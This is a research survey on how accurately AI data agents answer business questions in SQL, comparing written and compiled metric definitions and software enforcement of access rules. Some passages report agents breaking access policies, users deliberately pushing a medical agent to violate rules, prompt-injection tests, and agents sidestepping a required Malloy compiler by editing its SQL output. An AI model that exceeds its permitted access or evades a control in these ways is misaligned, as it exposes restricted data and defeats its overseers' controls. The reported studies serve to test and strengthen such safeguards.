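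NL2SQL-BUGs mainly tests whether a model can recognise a wrong query. It contains 2,018 queries, 999 of them wrong, and the most common errors involve columns and tables, followed by filters and values. Six models judged the queries correctly 75.16% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. When they had to name the type of error, they recognised a missing filter in 36% to 71% of cases if the question stated the filter, but in at most 14% if the question only implied it. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably do better. The shop's closed-orders rule is harder still, because the question doesn't even imply it.

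A more recent study, *GRIPS* (Mitra, Tao and colleagues, 2026), separates errors in finding the data from errors in using it. In 64.7% of 153 wrong answers to 276 BIRD questions, the model had chosen the wrong field, value, filter or join. In another 32.0% it had found the right data but applied the wrong operation, such as the wrong aggregation or comparison, and in 3.3% it produced no usable query. On questions about athletes' medal records, the shares among 484 wrong answers were 53.9%, 43.2% and 2.9%. Each answer got one label, for its first error, so a query with both a bad filter and a bad sum counts only as a bad filter. The share of wrong operations may therefore be too low.

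Wrong filters are even more common in questions from a real business. In *EntSQL*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,066 questions from one company's records on finance, treasury, staff and other matters, and classified 982 failures by one model, Qwen 3.6 Max. Wrong filters accounted for 54.6% of the failures, the wrong scope (such as the wrong reporting period or business unit) for 14.4%, and wrong aggregation for 10.0%. The remaining 21.1% included errors in joins, calculations and syntax. These shares come from one model and one company, but the task is much closer to a data agent's work than the questions in BIRD are.

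Some of the apparent errors in such studies are faults in the tests. Shen and colleagues set aside 1,905 of the 12,340 queries they collected, or 15.4%, mostly because the official answer was wrong or the question was ambiguous. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), an AI reviewed the answers that a strict automatic check had rejected and found a real semantic error in only 35.0% of them. For two of the models, human experts also judged that 15% to 18% of the answers the check had accepted were wrong.

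### Missing information and faulty SQL

Most of these studies classify what is wrong with a query, but to fix the problem, a company also needs to know why the model got it wrong. A model may leave out the closed-orders filter because it was never given the rule, or it may have the rule in its prompt and fail to apply it. Written definitions can help in the first case, but in the second the model already has the rule.

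One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a good analyst from outside the company could have written the correct query from the question and the schema alone. For the shipping fees, the analyst could have, because the keys in the two tables show that an order can have several lines. That error is therefore faulty SQL. Defining shipping revenue as the sum of `shipping_fee` wouldn't prevent it, because the faulty query already calculates that sum. The return-rate error is also faulty SQL if the table contains the numbers of returns and sales. If it contains only percentages, no query can calculate the correct figure.

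For revenue, the answer is no, because nothing in the schema shows that open orders don't count.

The error in the stock example could come from missing information or from faulty SQL. A column called `quantity` might contain daily counts or movements in and out of the shop. With movements, the values for the same three days could be 40, −2 and 3, and adding them up would correctly give 41. If the schema doesn't show which kind of column it is, the model lacks information it needs. If a description identifies the numbers as daily counts and the model still adds them up, the SQL is faulty.

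Both causes appear in studies of failures. *MCI-SQL* (2026) found that most errors in its own system occurred when the model wrote the query, mainly because the model understood the business logic poorly and chose the wrong filters. *ZAS-SQL* (2026) used a language model to look for patterns in 1,725 failures by DeepSeek-V3 on Spider. One pattern was missing information, because the schema didn't explain what the data meant or which values it contained. The other patterns were faulty SQL, including unnecessary joins and mistakes on questions too complex to answer in one pass.

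Liao and colleagues come closest to measuring the two causes separately. They gave 212 of their questions to human experts and to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run a query, inspect the result and try again. Both answered under three conditions: with only the question and schema, with a long company document as well, and with a short extract of the relevant rules.

| Information supplied | Experts correct | Agent correct |
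|---|---|---|
| Question and schema | 71 (33.5%) | 13 (6.1%) |
| With the company document | 98 (46.2%) | 31 (14.6%) |
| With the relevant rules | 178 (84.0%) | 43 (20.3%) |

Missing information was the main obstacle for the experts, since the short extract raised their score by 107 questions. The same extract raised the agent's score by only 30, and the agent still got 169 questions wrong when given the relevant rules. So most of its remaining errors were probably failures to turn the rules into SQL.

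The experiment may exaggerate this. On the finance questions, eight AI systems averaged only 0.1% even with the extracts, possibly because the extracts omitted something the experts already knew. The agent also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer among the strongest models. Still, the agent improved when it got the rules, and it improved more with a short extract than with a long document. Supplying definitions should therefore reduce errors from missing information, but a company will still have to deal with faulty SQL.

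Sometimes only the user has the missing information. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) examined 64 wrong answers from a strong system and separated real mistakes from cases where the model had chosen a different but reasonable reading of the question. *PremiseSQL* (2026), a test of 1,800 deliberately flawed questions, has a category for those that leave out an essential assumption or constraint. The shop manager who asks about stock might mean every tin in the building, or only those that no customer has reserved. Zhang argues that nothing inside a data system can establish which the user meant, so the agent has to ask.

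## Do governed definitions make answers more accurate?

Definitions given to the model as context can improve a data agent's answers by supplying missing information. When software compiles the definitions into SQL, they can also prevent faulty queries, because the model no longer writes the joins and sums. Most published tests measure only one of these effects or measure both together, and companies that sell analytics software ran most of the tests.

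### Definitions as text in the prompt

Rumiantsau and Fokeev tested the context form in April 2026 on Contoso, Microsoft's sample database about a fictional retailer. The database has 25 tables and contains sales from 2007 to 2009. Their 100 questions ranged from simple counts to requests with ambiguous business terms, and each had a reference query that returns the correct rows.

Three models answered every question under two conditions. In one, the model received only the question and the schema. In the other, it also received about 9,000 characters of definitions that an analyst had written by hand, covering formulas, default tables and oddities in the data. The model had one attempt at each question, with no tools and no chance to repair a failed query. The results cover 99 questions, after one was excluded because its reference query needed more memory than the database allowed.

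| Model | Schema only | With definitions | Right only with definitions | Right only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 questions | 5 questions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 questions | 8 questions |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 questions | 4 questions |

In this paired design, each model is tested on the same questions under both conditions, so the gain of 17 to 23 percentage points can't come from easier questions or a better model.

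The difference between the two conditions could still come from luck, so Rumiantsau and Fokeev checked this with McNemar's test, which looks only at the questions where the two conditions gave different outcomes. Opus 4.7 had 27 such questions, split 22 to 5. If the definitions made no difference, each question would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 660 tries (p = 0.0015). The splits for the other two models would be even less likely to occur by chance.

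The last column of the table shows that, with the definitions, every model also missed a few questions it had answered correctly from the schema alone. Some definitions may have misled the models, or their answers may vary from one run to the next. With one run per condition, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Many of the errors that the definitions fixed came from missing information. Contoso's inventory table holds daily stock counts, and models that had only the schema often added them all up, which made the stock about a thousand times too high. The data also stops on 31 December 2009, so a model that counted "last quarter" back from today's date got an empty result. The definitions supplied the rule for calculating stock and the date to count back from.

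Nearly a third of the answers were still wrong. Rumiantsau and Fokeev attribute most of these errors to calculations that the text didn't define, such as percentiles and correlations, and to questions that needed structurally complex queries. They expect a longer text to fix these errors, but they didn't test one.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers even though it was one of the three models in the test. Cube's *semantic-layer-benchmark*, the project's public page, wrongly describes the judge as different from all three. Because the same judge graded both conditions, any favouritism should mostly cancel out when each model's gain is calculated. It could still distort the comparison between models, and 99 questions are too few to detect a difference of a few points. Rumiantsau and Fokeev's conclusion that the choice among these models hardly matters is therefore less well supported than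 their main result.

A bigger problem may be that the analyst who wrote the definitions knew the dataset and may have seen drafts of the questions. The paper states only that the analyst had not seen them "in their final form". Definitions written by someone who had seen no version of the questions might have helped less.

Cube also has a commercial interest in the result, but other researchers have found similar gains. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite the BIRD study, which added a sentence of background knowledge to each question. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 34.9% to 54.9%, and human experts' accuracy rose from 72.4% to 93.0%. These results and the gains that Liao and colleagues measured on company records are good evidence that written definitions help when the schema leaves out information needed to answer the question.

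### Compiled definitions

Ganz and Perigaud tested the compiled form on 11 questions about an insurance company. The questions come from a larger set that Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob published in 2023 for the data company data.world. Their study tested whether GPT-4 would do better with a knowledge graph, a map of business concepts and the links between them, than with ordinary tables. According to Rumiantsau and Fokeev, accuracy rose from 16.7% with tables to 54.2% with the graph. GPT-4 wrote the whole query in both cases, though in a different language for the graph, so the gain didn't come from compilation.

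In the dbt Labs test, two models answered each question 20 times with generated queries and 20 times with queries that MetricFlow compiled. Three questions needed more joins than MetricFlow allows, so Ganz and Perigaud reran the test after adding three pre-joined tables.

| Questions | Sonnet 4.6, generated | Sonnet 4.6, compiled | GPT-5.3 Codex, generated | GPT-5.3 Codex, compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
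| 8 covered, original tables | 62.5% | 100% | 51.2% | 100% |
| 3 not covered, original tables | 70.0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| All 11, original tables | 64.5% | 72.7% | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| All 11, with added tables | 90.0% | 98.2% | 84.1% | 100% |

On the original tables, the compiled form led by 8 points overall because it was far ahead on the questions it covered, although it answered none of the others correctly. At these accuracy rates, it would have fallen behind generated queries with either model if it had covered fewer than about two thirds of the questions.

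The added tables also helped the models that wrote their own SQL. Sonnet's generated queries gained 25.5 points and Codex's gained 19.6, more than the compiled form's remaining leads of 8.2 and 15.9 points. A company that installs a semantic layer and tidies its tables at the same time could easily credit the layer with both improvements.

Ganz and Perigaud had a language model design the new tables so that the layer could answer all 11 questions. The scores of 98.2% and 100% therefore apply to questions known in advance. The generated queries also had one advantage, because the prompt contained the entire schema, which Ganz and Perigaud call impractical for larger datasets.

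Running each question 20 times shows how consistent the answers are, but the test still covers only 11 questions. A single question that a model always gets wrong lowers its score by 9 points.

The model using the compiled form also had metric definitions to choose from, while the model writing SQL had only the schema. Some of the gap between the two methods may therefore come from the definitions themselves, which a company could also supply as text.

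### Refusals and wrong figures

Ganz and Perigaud also claim that the semantic layer "never silently returns wrong data." If this is true, it may matter more than a few points of accuracy, because a user who gets an error message can ask an analyst but may put a wrong figure in a report without knowing it is wrong.

Their article gives accuracy scores but doesn't separate the compiled form's failures into refusals and wrong figures. Sonnet's 98.2% means 4 of its 220 answers failed. Opus 4.6 did worse in a preliminary run, scoring about 87.5% on the covered questions at every level of reasoning effort. dbt Labs' *Comparing models and thinking effort* reports that each model answered every question five times in that run. Opus's score is therefore 35 correct answers out of 40, which a model would get by failing one of the eight questions every time.

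Other models answered all eight questions correctly, so the necessary definitions existed. Opus may have requested the wrong metric, returned the result in a form the grader rejected, or given up. Only the first would contradict the claim, and the published scores are consistent with all three.

Even so, "never" is too strong, because Ganz and Perigaud's own guarantee applies only when the model picks the right metric and dimensions. If the model picks an existing metric that is wrong for the question, MetricFlow can't detect the mistake.

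Other similar systems do return wrong figures. Dialpad's agent did so for roughly one in five of the requests that ran. Omni, an analytics company, has an agent that also sends every query through a compiled semantic layer. Omni reports that the agent returned an answer to all 100 questions and got 95 right. The other five were therefore wrong answers, unless Omni counts a message such as "I can't find this" as an answer.

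There is better support for the weaker claim that a strict compiled system gives correct answers or refusals in many cases where the figure would otherwise be wrong. Ai tested one on all 44 questions in the data.world set, running each three times, and compared it with a model that wrote SQL from the schema. The main analysis covers 38 of the questions, or 114 runs.

| Outcome of 114 runs | Generated SQL | Ai's compiled system |
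|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78 | 113 |
| Wrong figure | 29 | 0 |
| Right figure, but possibly by coincidence | 7 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 |

The "coincidence" row contains seven queries that returned the right figure but that the judge, another language model, flagged as likely to fail on different data. Even if all seven count as correct, the compiled system had far fewer failures.

Ai acknowledges developing the compiler while looking at these same questions and choosing the six exclusions after seeing the results. Over all 44 questions, the compiled system answered 38 correctly on all three runs, compared with 22 for generated SQL, so the exclusions don't explain the gap. But the compiled system could retry once after a refusal, and it had business definitions that the other model lacked. Ai therefore doesn't attribute the improvement to compilation alone.

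Two of the excluded questions also show how easy the fan-out mistake is to make. Ai removed them because the benchmark's own reference queries contained joins that could multiply rows, so a model could lose marks for avoiding the error.

### A perfect score without approved definitions

*How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) reports a perfect score on dbt's 11 questions without any hand-written definitions. PyDough is a small query language for analytics made by Muller-Molina's company, Bodo. When the model DeepSeek Pro wrote its queries in PyDough, all 220 answers were correct on the original tables.

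Bodo's software first counted the empty and distinct values in each column of the database, noted the most common values, and had a language model describe each column from these statistics. It stored the descriptions in a graph that also records how the tables relate. One link needed to answer the questions ran through a table missing from the schema, so the software had to infer the link from column names and data.

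To find total premiums per policy holder, the model writes an expression that follows the links from holders to policies to premiums and adds up the amounts. A compiler translates the expression into SQL, including the joins. If the model names a property or link that isn't in the graph, the compiler returns an error before any query runs.

A model using PyDough doesn't write join conditions, but it still chooses which links to follow, what to add up and which filters to apply. Muller-Molina's statement that the model "cannot get a join wrong, because it never writes one" is therefore true only of the join conditions. Muller-Molina also mentions that some runs took different paths to the same answer. PyDough restricts the model more than SQL does, but less than a list of approved metrics does.

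The language may not be the only reason for the pipeline's accuracy. For each question, the pipeline makes about 11 calls to language models. It writes five trial queries to find the relevant columns, then three candidate answers. If the candidates return different results, another model call chooses between them. Muller-Molina doesn't report how well DeepSeek Pro does when it writes ordinary SQL with the same voting and column descriptions.

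Muller-Molina says that joins are most of the difficulty in the insurance database, and software can often work out joins by examining the data. But it can't tell from the data that a company excludes open orders from revenue, because open orders look like any other sales. A perfect score on the 11 insurance questions is therefore weak evidence that a company can do without approved definitions.

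Cube had already reported 100% on the same 11 questions, using its own compiled layer with a question-answering tool called Delphi. Once several systems score at or near 100%, the questions are too easy to show which is best.

### Is the context form a lower bound?

Rumiantsau and Fokeev call the gain from their text "a lower bound" on what the compiled form could provide, reasoning that a model may ignore a definition in its prompt, whereas an engine always applies it. But they didn't test the compiled form on their 99 questions, and they call its additional benefit an open question.

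Their reasoning holds for questions that the compiled definitions cover, if the model makes the right request. The engine can't answer other questions, but a model that writes its own SQL may still succeed. Codex succeeded every time on the three questions that MetricFlow couldn't express. If many questions fall outside the definitions, the compiled form can score lower overall than the same definitions written as text.

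Ye found such a case using DABStep, a test that the payments company Adyen and the AI company Hugging Face built about card transactions and their fees. The hard part is knowing the business rules. For example, an empty field in a fee rule means the rule applies to every value, but a model given only the schema will probably treat it as missing data.

Four models received these rules either as definitions to look up one at a time or as Adyen's original 22,000-character manual (approximate length) in the prompt. Ye's database views, which used the formulas from the same definitions, could answer 176 of the 332 hard questions and gave the correct answer to all 176.

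| Model | Manual in prompt, covered questions | Looked-up definitions, covered questions | Looked-up definitions, all hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 14.8% | 60.8% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 38.1% | 62.7% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.5% | 73.9% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | 49.4% | 94.9% | 77.4% |

On the covered questions, the views scored 39 points higher than the looked-up definitions with the weakest model and 5 points higher with the strongest. The advantage would probably be smaller in practice, because Ye's code, not an agent, chose the view and filled in the merchant and dates from the wording of each question.

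The views cover none of the other 156 hard questions, so they can score at most 53% on the full hard set. Every model scored higher than that with the looked-up definitions. The context form is therefore not a lower bound here, although writing more views could raise the 53% limit.

### Definitions that the model doesn't use

The gap between the first two columns of Ye's table is larger than most of the gaps between looked-up definitions and views. Ye looked for the reason in the SQL. Matching a fee to a transaction takes six conditions, and the models that looked up the rule included all six in 39% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. With the manual in the prompt, they did so in only 3% to 9% of cases, even though the manual also contained the rule, as one passage in a long document.

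Ye also tested the look-up tools with the text of the definitions removed. The models could still search by name, but each search returned a message that no documentation was available. Adding these empty tools to a bare schema raised accuracy on the hard questions by at most 15 points. Restoring the text raised it by another 26 to 36 points, so most of the benefit came from the definitions.

The benefit was limited to fees, the subject the definitions described. On hard questions about other subjects, looked-up definitions had no clear advantage over the manual, and on easy questions the manual did better with all four models.

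DABStep's answers are not public, so Ye reconstructed them from submissions to its public leaderboard. The benchmark's official graders checked two of the conditions for GLM. On the hard questions, they scored it at 51.9% with looked-up definitions and 18.8% with the manual. Ye's own figures were slightly higher, at 55.1% and 22.9%, but the gap was almost the same.

Giving an agent search tools doesn't always help. Rumiantsau and Fokeev mention an internal experiment in which an agent with search tools and equivalent definitions did no better than a model with only the schema. They give no details, but their text was much shorter than Adyen's manual. A model may be able to use a few pages directly but need an index for anything longer.

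### Two vendors, opposite results

MotherDuck, a database company that sells a text layer called Guides, also compared the two forms on DABStep in *Do AI Agents Need a Semantic Layer?* (2026). A strong model, Fable, received the manual and 26 questions with their answers. It wrote one set of definitions as text with pieces of SQL, and another in Malloy, a language for defining and querying business data that compiles into SQL. Cheaper models then answered about 400 other questions.

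The text version reached 100% accuracy. MotherDuck's *AI Writes the Semantic Layer* reports that the best Malloy version reached 95% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens. About 40% of the time in early Malloy runs, the agents compiled their Malloy query, then copied and edited the resulting SQL, until the testers blocked them from running SQL.

This was a hard test for the compiled form. The agents had to write queries in Malloy, which is much rarer than SQL in models' training data, whereas an agent using MetricFlow only fills in the names of metrics and dimensions. The manual also contained ready-made SQL, and one of the presenters called the comparison "a home game for SQL". They thought more work could have brought Malloy to 100% as well.

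A perfect score from a text layer can also depend on a particular model. MotherDuck's *The Surprising Truth About AI-Native Semantic Layers* describes an earlier text layer that reached 100% on 445 DABStep questions. Its developer ran the questions, had a stronger model revise the text after each failure, and repeated this until no errors remained. The developer warns that the last few points came from fitting the text to one model, Gemini 3 Flash, and that two departments using different models could get different answers from the same text. The same questions were used to revise the text and to score it, so the score doesn't predict accuracy on new ones.

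Omni got the opposite result on 100 questions its staff had asked in their own work. Its agent chose fields and filters, and an engine compiled the query. A coding agent from another company received the same semantic model as a file, with instructions for using it, and wrote its own SQL. Omni's agent got 95 questions right, and the coding agent got about 74.

Omni found that the coding agent usually located the right definitions and then wrote faulty SQL. When asked for the top five marketing campaigns, it read a comment warning that joining campaigns to sales through campaign members would inflate the totals, but it wrote that join anyway and reported a campaign worth $55.5 billion. An engine with a fixed join path would have prevented the error.

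The 21-point gap is partly due to tuning. It was about 8 points before Omni's staff added missing metrics, clearer descriptions and sample queries to the semantic model. These changes raised the Omni agent's score by about 20 points and the coding agent's by 7. Omni takes this as evidence that better definitions help more when the agent has to use them. But if the staff made the changes after studying these 100 questions, the larger gap may not carry over to new questions.

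Omni's agent had other advantages. A second agent reviewed its answers before the user saw them, and the grading rubrics drew on Omni's own semantic model. The coding agent had to search a file too large to read at once, and Ye's models rarely applied the full fee rule when it was in a long manual. A fairer comparison would have given the coding agent a reviewer and a tool for looking up one definition at a time.

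## Which rules hold only when software enforces them?

A metric definition specifies which orders count as service revenue, while a separate access rule specifies whose orders the person asking may see. Companies tolerate fewer mistakes with access rules than with formulas. An agent that gets one revenue figure in fifty wrong may still be worth using, but probably not if it shows one manager in fifty another region's data.

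Pillai designed the car-dealership test to measure both kinds of mistake. Of its 100 questions, 82 need a query, and the agent should decline the other 18 or ask what the user means. The questions come from four invented users: a national administrator, the manager of the West region, someone from one dealer group and someone from a single dealership.

### GROUND and three simpler systems

Four systems answered every question using the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. The first received only the schema, and the second received descriptions of the tables and columns that matched keywords in the question. The third received the approved definitions of metrics and dimensions. The fourth, GROUND, received those definitions, the approved joins and the user's access rule. Only GROUND had a validator, which could send a faulty query back for up to three revisions.

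Some of the validator's checks depend on the question. For example, if the question asks for the number of repair orders, the query must count distinct order numbers, not order lines. If the question covers a period, the query must filter by date. Every query must contain the user's own restriction.

| Result | Schema only | Matching descriptions | Definitions | GROUND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke row-level security | 78% | 53% | 35% | 0% |
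| Left out a required filter | 78% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Used the wrong grain | 15% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct figures, of 82 questions | 0% | 0% | 50% | 95% |
| Correct refusals, of 18 questions | 89% | 72% | 89% | 94% |
| Tokens per question | 2,140 | 1,574 | 6,102 | 10,714 |

The first two security figures count more than leaks, because the check also requires every query to exclude inactive dealers, a condition a model can't guess from the schema. In the schema-only system 78 queries ran, and in the second system 53 did, so apparently every query that ran failed the check, regardless of who asked. The second system looks safer only because fewer of its queries ran. The 35% is more informative because the definitions already covered inactive dealers, so the queries that failed lacked only the user's own restriction.

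The missing access rule also lowered the accuracy scores. The reference answers apply the rule, so giving the West manager a national total counts as both a security violation and a wrong answer. With definitions alone, the model gave 41 wrong answers and broke the access rule 35 times, so the missing rule could explain most of the wrong answers. GROUND gave four wrong answers. In three, the question didn't mention a year, and the reference answer covered a different period from the model's. In the fourth, the numbers were right but the layout was different.

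GROUND used about five times as many tokens as the schema-only system and took 1.3 times as long. Most of the extra tokens came from the definitions and rules in the prompt. These stay largely the same between questions, so Pillai expects that storing the processed prompt for reuse would remove much of the overhead.

A second test used real data: 271,718 complaints to the US road-safety regulator, along with recalls and safety ratings. Pillai wrote the answers to its 40 questions by hand and invented an access rule under which a manufacturer's analyst sees only complaints about that manufacturer. The rule is harder to apply when a manufacturer has several brands. An analyst at Ford Motor Company, for instance, may see complaints about both Fords and Lincolns. The three simpler systems broke the rule on 25% to 33% of the questions and got 62% to 68% of the figures right. GROUND never broke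 it and got every figure right.

For the third test, Pillai wrote 40 deliberately difficult questions about the same complaints and tried four models on them. Sixteen were requests for plausible metrics that nobody had defined, such as an "injury rate". The second column shows the average for the two systems that had no definitions.

| Model | Correct figures without definitions | Correct figures with GROUND | Filter or security violations with GROUND | Correct refusals with GROUND |
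|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50% | 86% | 0% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71% | 91% | 0% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 60% | 0% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32% | 25% | 0% | 71% |

Without GROUND, the models broke the access rule on 7.5% to 13% of these questions. With it, none did in any of three runs, but GPT-5.2 and Llama did not give more correct figures. Only 63% of Llama's queries ran. Pillai suggests that the long prompt overburdened the model. Another possible reason is that a query produces no figure if it still fails the checks after three revisions.

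### The missing test

Pillai concludes that "only enforcement delivers governance", but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of enforcing a rule from the effect of telling the model about it. The system with definitions received the user's identity but not the access rule, so it couldn't follow the rule.

| | Access rule not in the prompt | Access rule in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **No validator** | The three simpler systems | Not tested |
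| **Validator** | Not tested | GROUND |

The upper right is missing a test of the same model with the access rule in its prompt and nothing to check the query. Ahmed's small experiment also lacks this test, because the agent that broke the access rules seven times had no policy stage.

GROUND's log gives some idea of the missing test's likely result. The validator sent back only 9 of the 82 queries. The other 73 passed every check on the first attempt, so the model had followed the access rule without enforcement. At most nine queries would have broken the access rule without the validator, and some of those may have been sent back for a bad join or a missing date instead. The prompt therefore probably accounts for most of the fall from 35 security violations to none.

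However, even a small remainder matters with access rules. If one of the nine queries broke the access rule, a company whose users ask 1,000 such questions a day would have about 12 violations a day.

As Pillai acknowledges, the scoring also has a weakness because the validator and the scorer use the same checks and would miss the same violations. The checks raised no false alarms on the reference queries, but this doesn't prove that they catch every bad query. The real-data test offers some independent support because GROUND's figures matched all the handwritten answers, and a query that included another manufacturer's complaints would usually have produced different figures.

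### Access rules in the prompt, without a validator

Fei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, come closest to the missing test for databases. They took questions from three public test sets, including Spider and BIRD, and had a language model invent plausible job roles for each of the 53 databases. Human reviewers approved the roles. Each role has a policy listing the tables, columns and operations it may use. The benchmark contains 21,502 question-role pairs. For each pair, the model being tested gets the policy in its prompt and must either write a query that respects it or refuse.

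GPT-5 had a low but nonzero violation rate on Spider. On the harder BIRD questions, a small specialised model from the data company Snowflake broke the policy in 65.1% of cases. Refusal was the right response in 65% of the BIRD pairs, so a model that ignored the policy would have done about as badly. Fei and colleagues also found that a model might apply the policy correctly in its reasoning and then write a query that broke it. Extra training and worked examples in the prompt had limited effect.

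These policies restrict columns and tables, but the West manager's rule restricts rows. A row rule may be easier to follow, because the model only has to add one condition to each query. Even so, the test shows that a policy in the prompt doesn't reliably stop violations, especially with weaker models.

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) describes a design in which a second model checks the first one's queries. The second model can also misread the policy, so the check may reduce violations but can't rule them out.

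### Written policies for other agents

Researchers have tested the same choice more thoroughly with agents that book flights or update medical records. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) ran each agent with and without software enforcement, always keeping the full written policy in the prompt. One software check confirms that a ticket belongs to the customer before the agent cancels it. In the runs without enforcement, the checks recorded violations but didn't block them.

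| Agent and model | Runs with a violation, prompt only | Tasks completed, prompt only | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline bookings, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

When users deliberately tried to get the medical agent to break a rule, it did so in 62% of runs. With the checks, the rate was zero in every test, but this follows from the design, because the software blocks any action it recognises as a violation. The more useful finding is that the checks didn't reduce the number of completed tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent reads the error message and tries a permitted action instead. The gains for the in-car and medical agents were unlikely to be due to chance, but those for the airline agent could have been.

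The prompt-only rates may be slightly too high, because a run counted as a violation if the agent couldn't supply a detail that a check needed, such as the customer's identity. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are also well behind current models. But the rules were in the prompt every time, and GPT-5 still broke at least one rule in about a fifth of ordinary tasks.

The medical test also bears on fixed metric tools. When the agent had two general-purpose tools for web requests, it broke a rule in 39% of runs. With eight narrower tools, each for one kind of request, the rate was 23% before any checks were added, but completed tasks also fell from 64% to 59%.

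How much enforcement helps depends heavily on which tasks are tested. In *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) translate a written policy into formal rules, and software checks every action against them. They first tested six customer-service tasks, each chosen because it tended to produce a particular violation, and enforcement raised success from 48% to 93%. They later ran all 164 airline and retail tasks on three strong models, with the written policy in the prompt both with and without enforcement. Enforcement raised success from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks.

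In the first trial, the agents under enforcement had no written policy in their prompts, which fills the other empty cell in the table above. They had to learn the rules from error messages and still completed 84 of 90 runs. The trial had only six tasks, so this is weak evidence that agents can do without the written policy.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested data access in a group of agents that looks for harmful side effects of medicines. With only written instructions, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests to a US Food and Drug Administration data service in 15 trials. When software enforced the rules, they made none, and all 15 trials still gave the right result but took about 20% longer.

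Enforcing rules in software can make agents less successful at ordinary tasks. In a test where the data contained malicious instructions, the software cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the agents succeeded on 62.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 83.7% for agents that relied on the prompt.

Smaller models break written policies far more often. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports at least one violation in 123 of 164 customer-service runs with one small model and in 151 of 163 with another.

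Telling a model about a rule can also take a stronger or weaker form. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested agents that had to carry out the steps of a project in a permitted order, each step only once unless the user ordered a repeat. Qwen3-235B, an open model, worked under four conditions, with 128 simulated projects in each:

| How the rules and progress reached the model | Faultless projects | Faultless projects, with reasoning |
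|---|---|---|
| Instructions and conversation only | 38% | 80% |
| Plus an accurate checklist | 55% | 80% |
| Plus an instruction for each request | 84% | 88% |
| Plus software that blocks forbidden steps | 98% | 95% |

Like a definition in the prompt, the checklist leaves the model to work out how it applies to each request. In the third condition, software works that out and the model only has to follow the result. Without reasoning, this brought the largest gain. The gap between the last two rows is less certain, because it partly depends on how the scorer treats refusals that quote a step's code. When the model could reason before each reply, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

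For a data agent, these results suggest a simple improvement. Software could look up the user and add one line to the prompt, such as "Restrict this query to dealers in the West," instead of giving the model the whole access policy. The model would probably comply more often, but this would not guarantee compliance.

### Enforcement at the database

GROUND's validator searches the query for the access rule. A database can instead apply the rule itself, whatever the query contains. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an administrator could restrict the West manager like this (with simplified names):

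```sql
ALTER TABLE repair_orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY west_only ON repair_orders
  FOR SELECT TO west_manager
  USING (dealer_id IN
    (SELECT dealer_id FROM dealers WHERE region = 'West'));
```

From then on, the database applies this condition to every query the manager's account runs on repair orders. The agent can write any SQL, but it never receives rows from other regions.

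Suppose repair orders across the country total $9 million in June. The West's come to $2 million, of which $1.6 million meets the definition of service revenue. A query with no filters would return $9 million from an unprotected database and $2 million from this one. The manager still gets a wrong figure, but it reveals nothing about other regions. Getting from $2 million to $1.6 million is a matter of correctness, which requires the definition and perhaps one of the validators that can prove a query's aggregation correct.

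The protection works only if the agent connects with the user's own permissions. If every question goes through one shared account, the database applies the same permissions to the West manager and the national administrator. Every table that holds restricted rows also needs protection. A rule on the table of dealers alone wouldn't have stopped the schema-only query in Pillai's test, because that query never used the table. Saved results need protection too, because a national total stored for one user could reach another without a new query.

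An agent can also leak restricted information before the main query runs. If a user asks about "Acme" and several customers have that name, the agent may list them and ask which one the user means. Ahmed therefore applies the access policy before the agent shows the list, so it contains only customers the user is allowed to know about.

However, database permissions can leave the user without a useful answer. Fei and colleagues give the example of a sales analyst who asks which departments earn the most per employee but is not allowed to read the employee table. Some databases return an error, while others hide the restricted values without warning, so the analyst may not realise that the result is incomplete. It therefore helps to put the rule in the prompt as well, so that the model can decline at once or explain that the figure covers only the West.

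Permissions also don't stop users from inferring a forbidden value from permitted ones. In another example from Fei and colleagues, someone who can't read salaries can estimate them from hourly wages and hours worked. A fixed list of metrics could have the same problem if it included both figures.

A database applies row and column permissions to generated SQL just as it does to a metric tool's query, so a company can secure access without restricting which questions the agent may try to answer. This weakens one argument for fixed metrics, because Agrawal counts access control among the difficulties of free-form queries.

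### Rules that software can decide

Software can enforce the West manager's rule because the rule depends only on who is logged in, but other rules for a data agent depend on more than the user's identity.

| Rule | What the decision depends on |
|---|---|
| The West manager sees only rows from the West | The user's login |
| Service revenue leaves out open orders | The query, and which metric the user wants |
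| The agent declines metrics that nobody has defined | Whether any definition fits the question |
| The agent asks when a request is vague | Whether the user could reasonably mean something else |
| The agent doesn't give unsupported causes | Whether the evidence supports the explanation |

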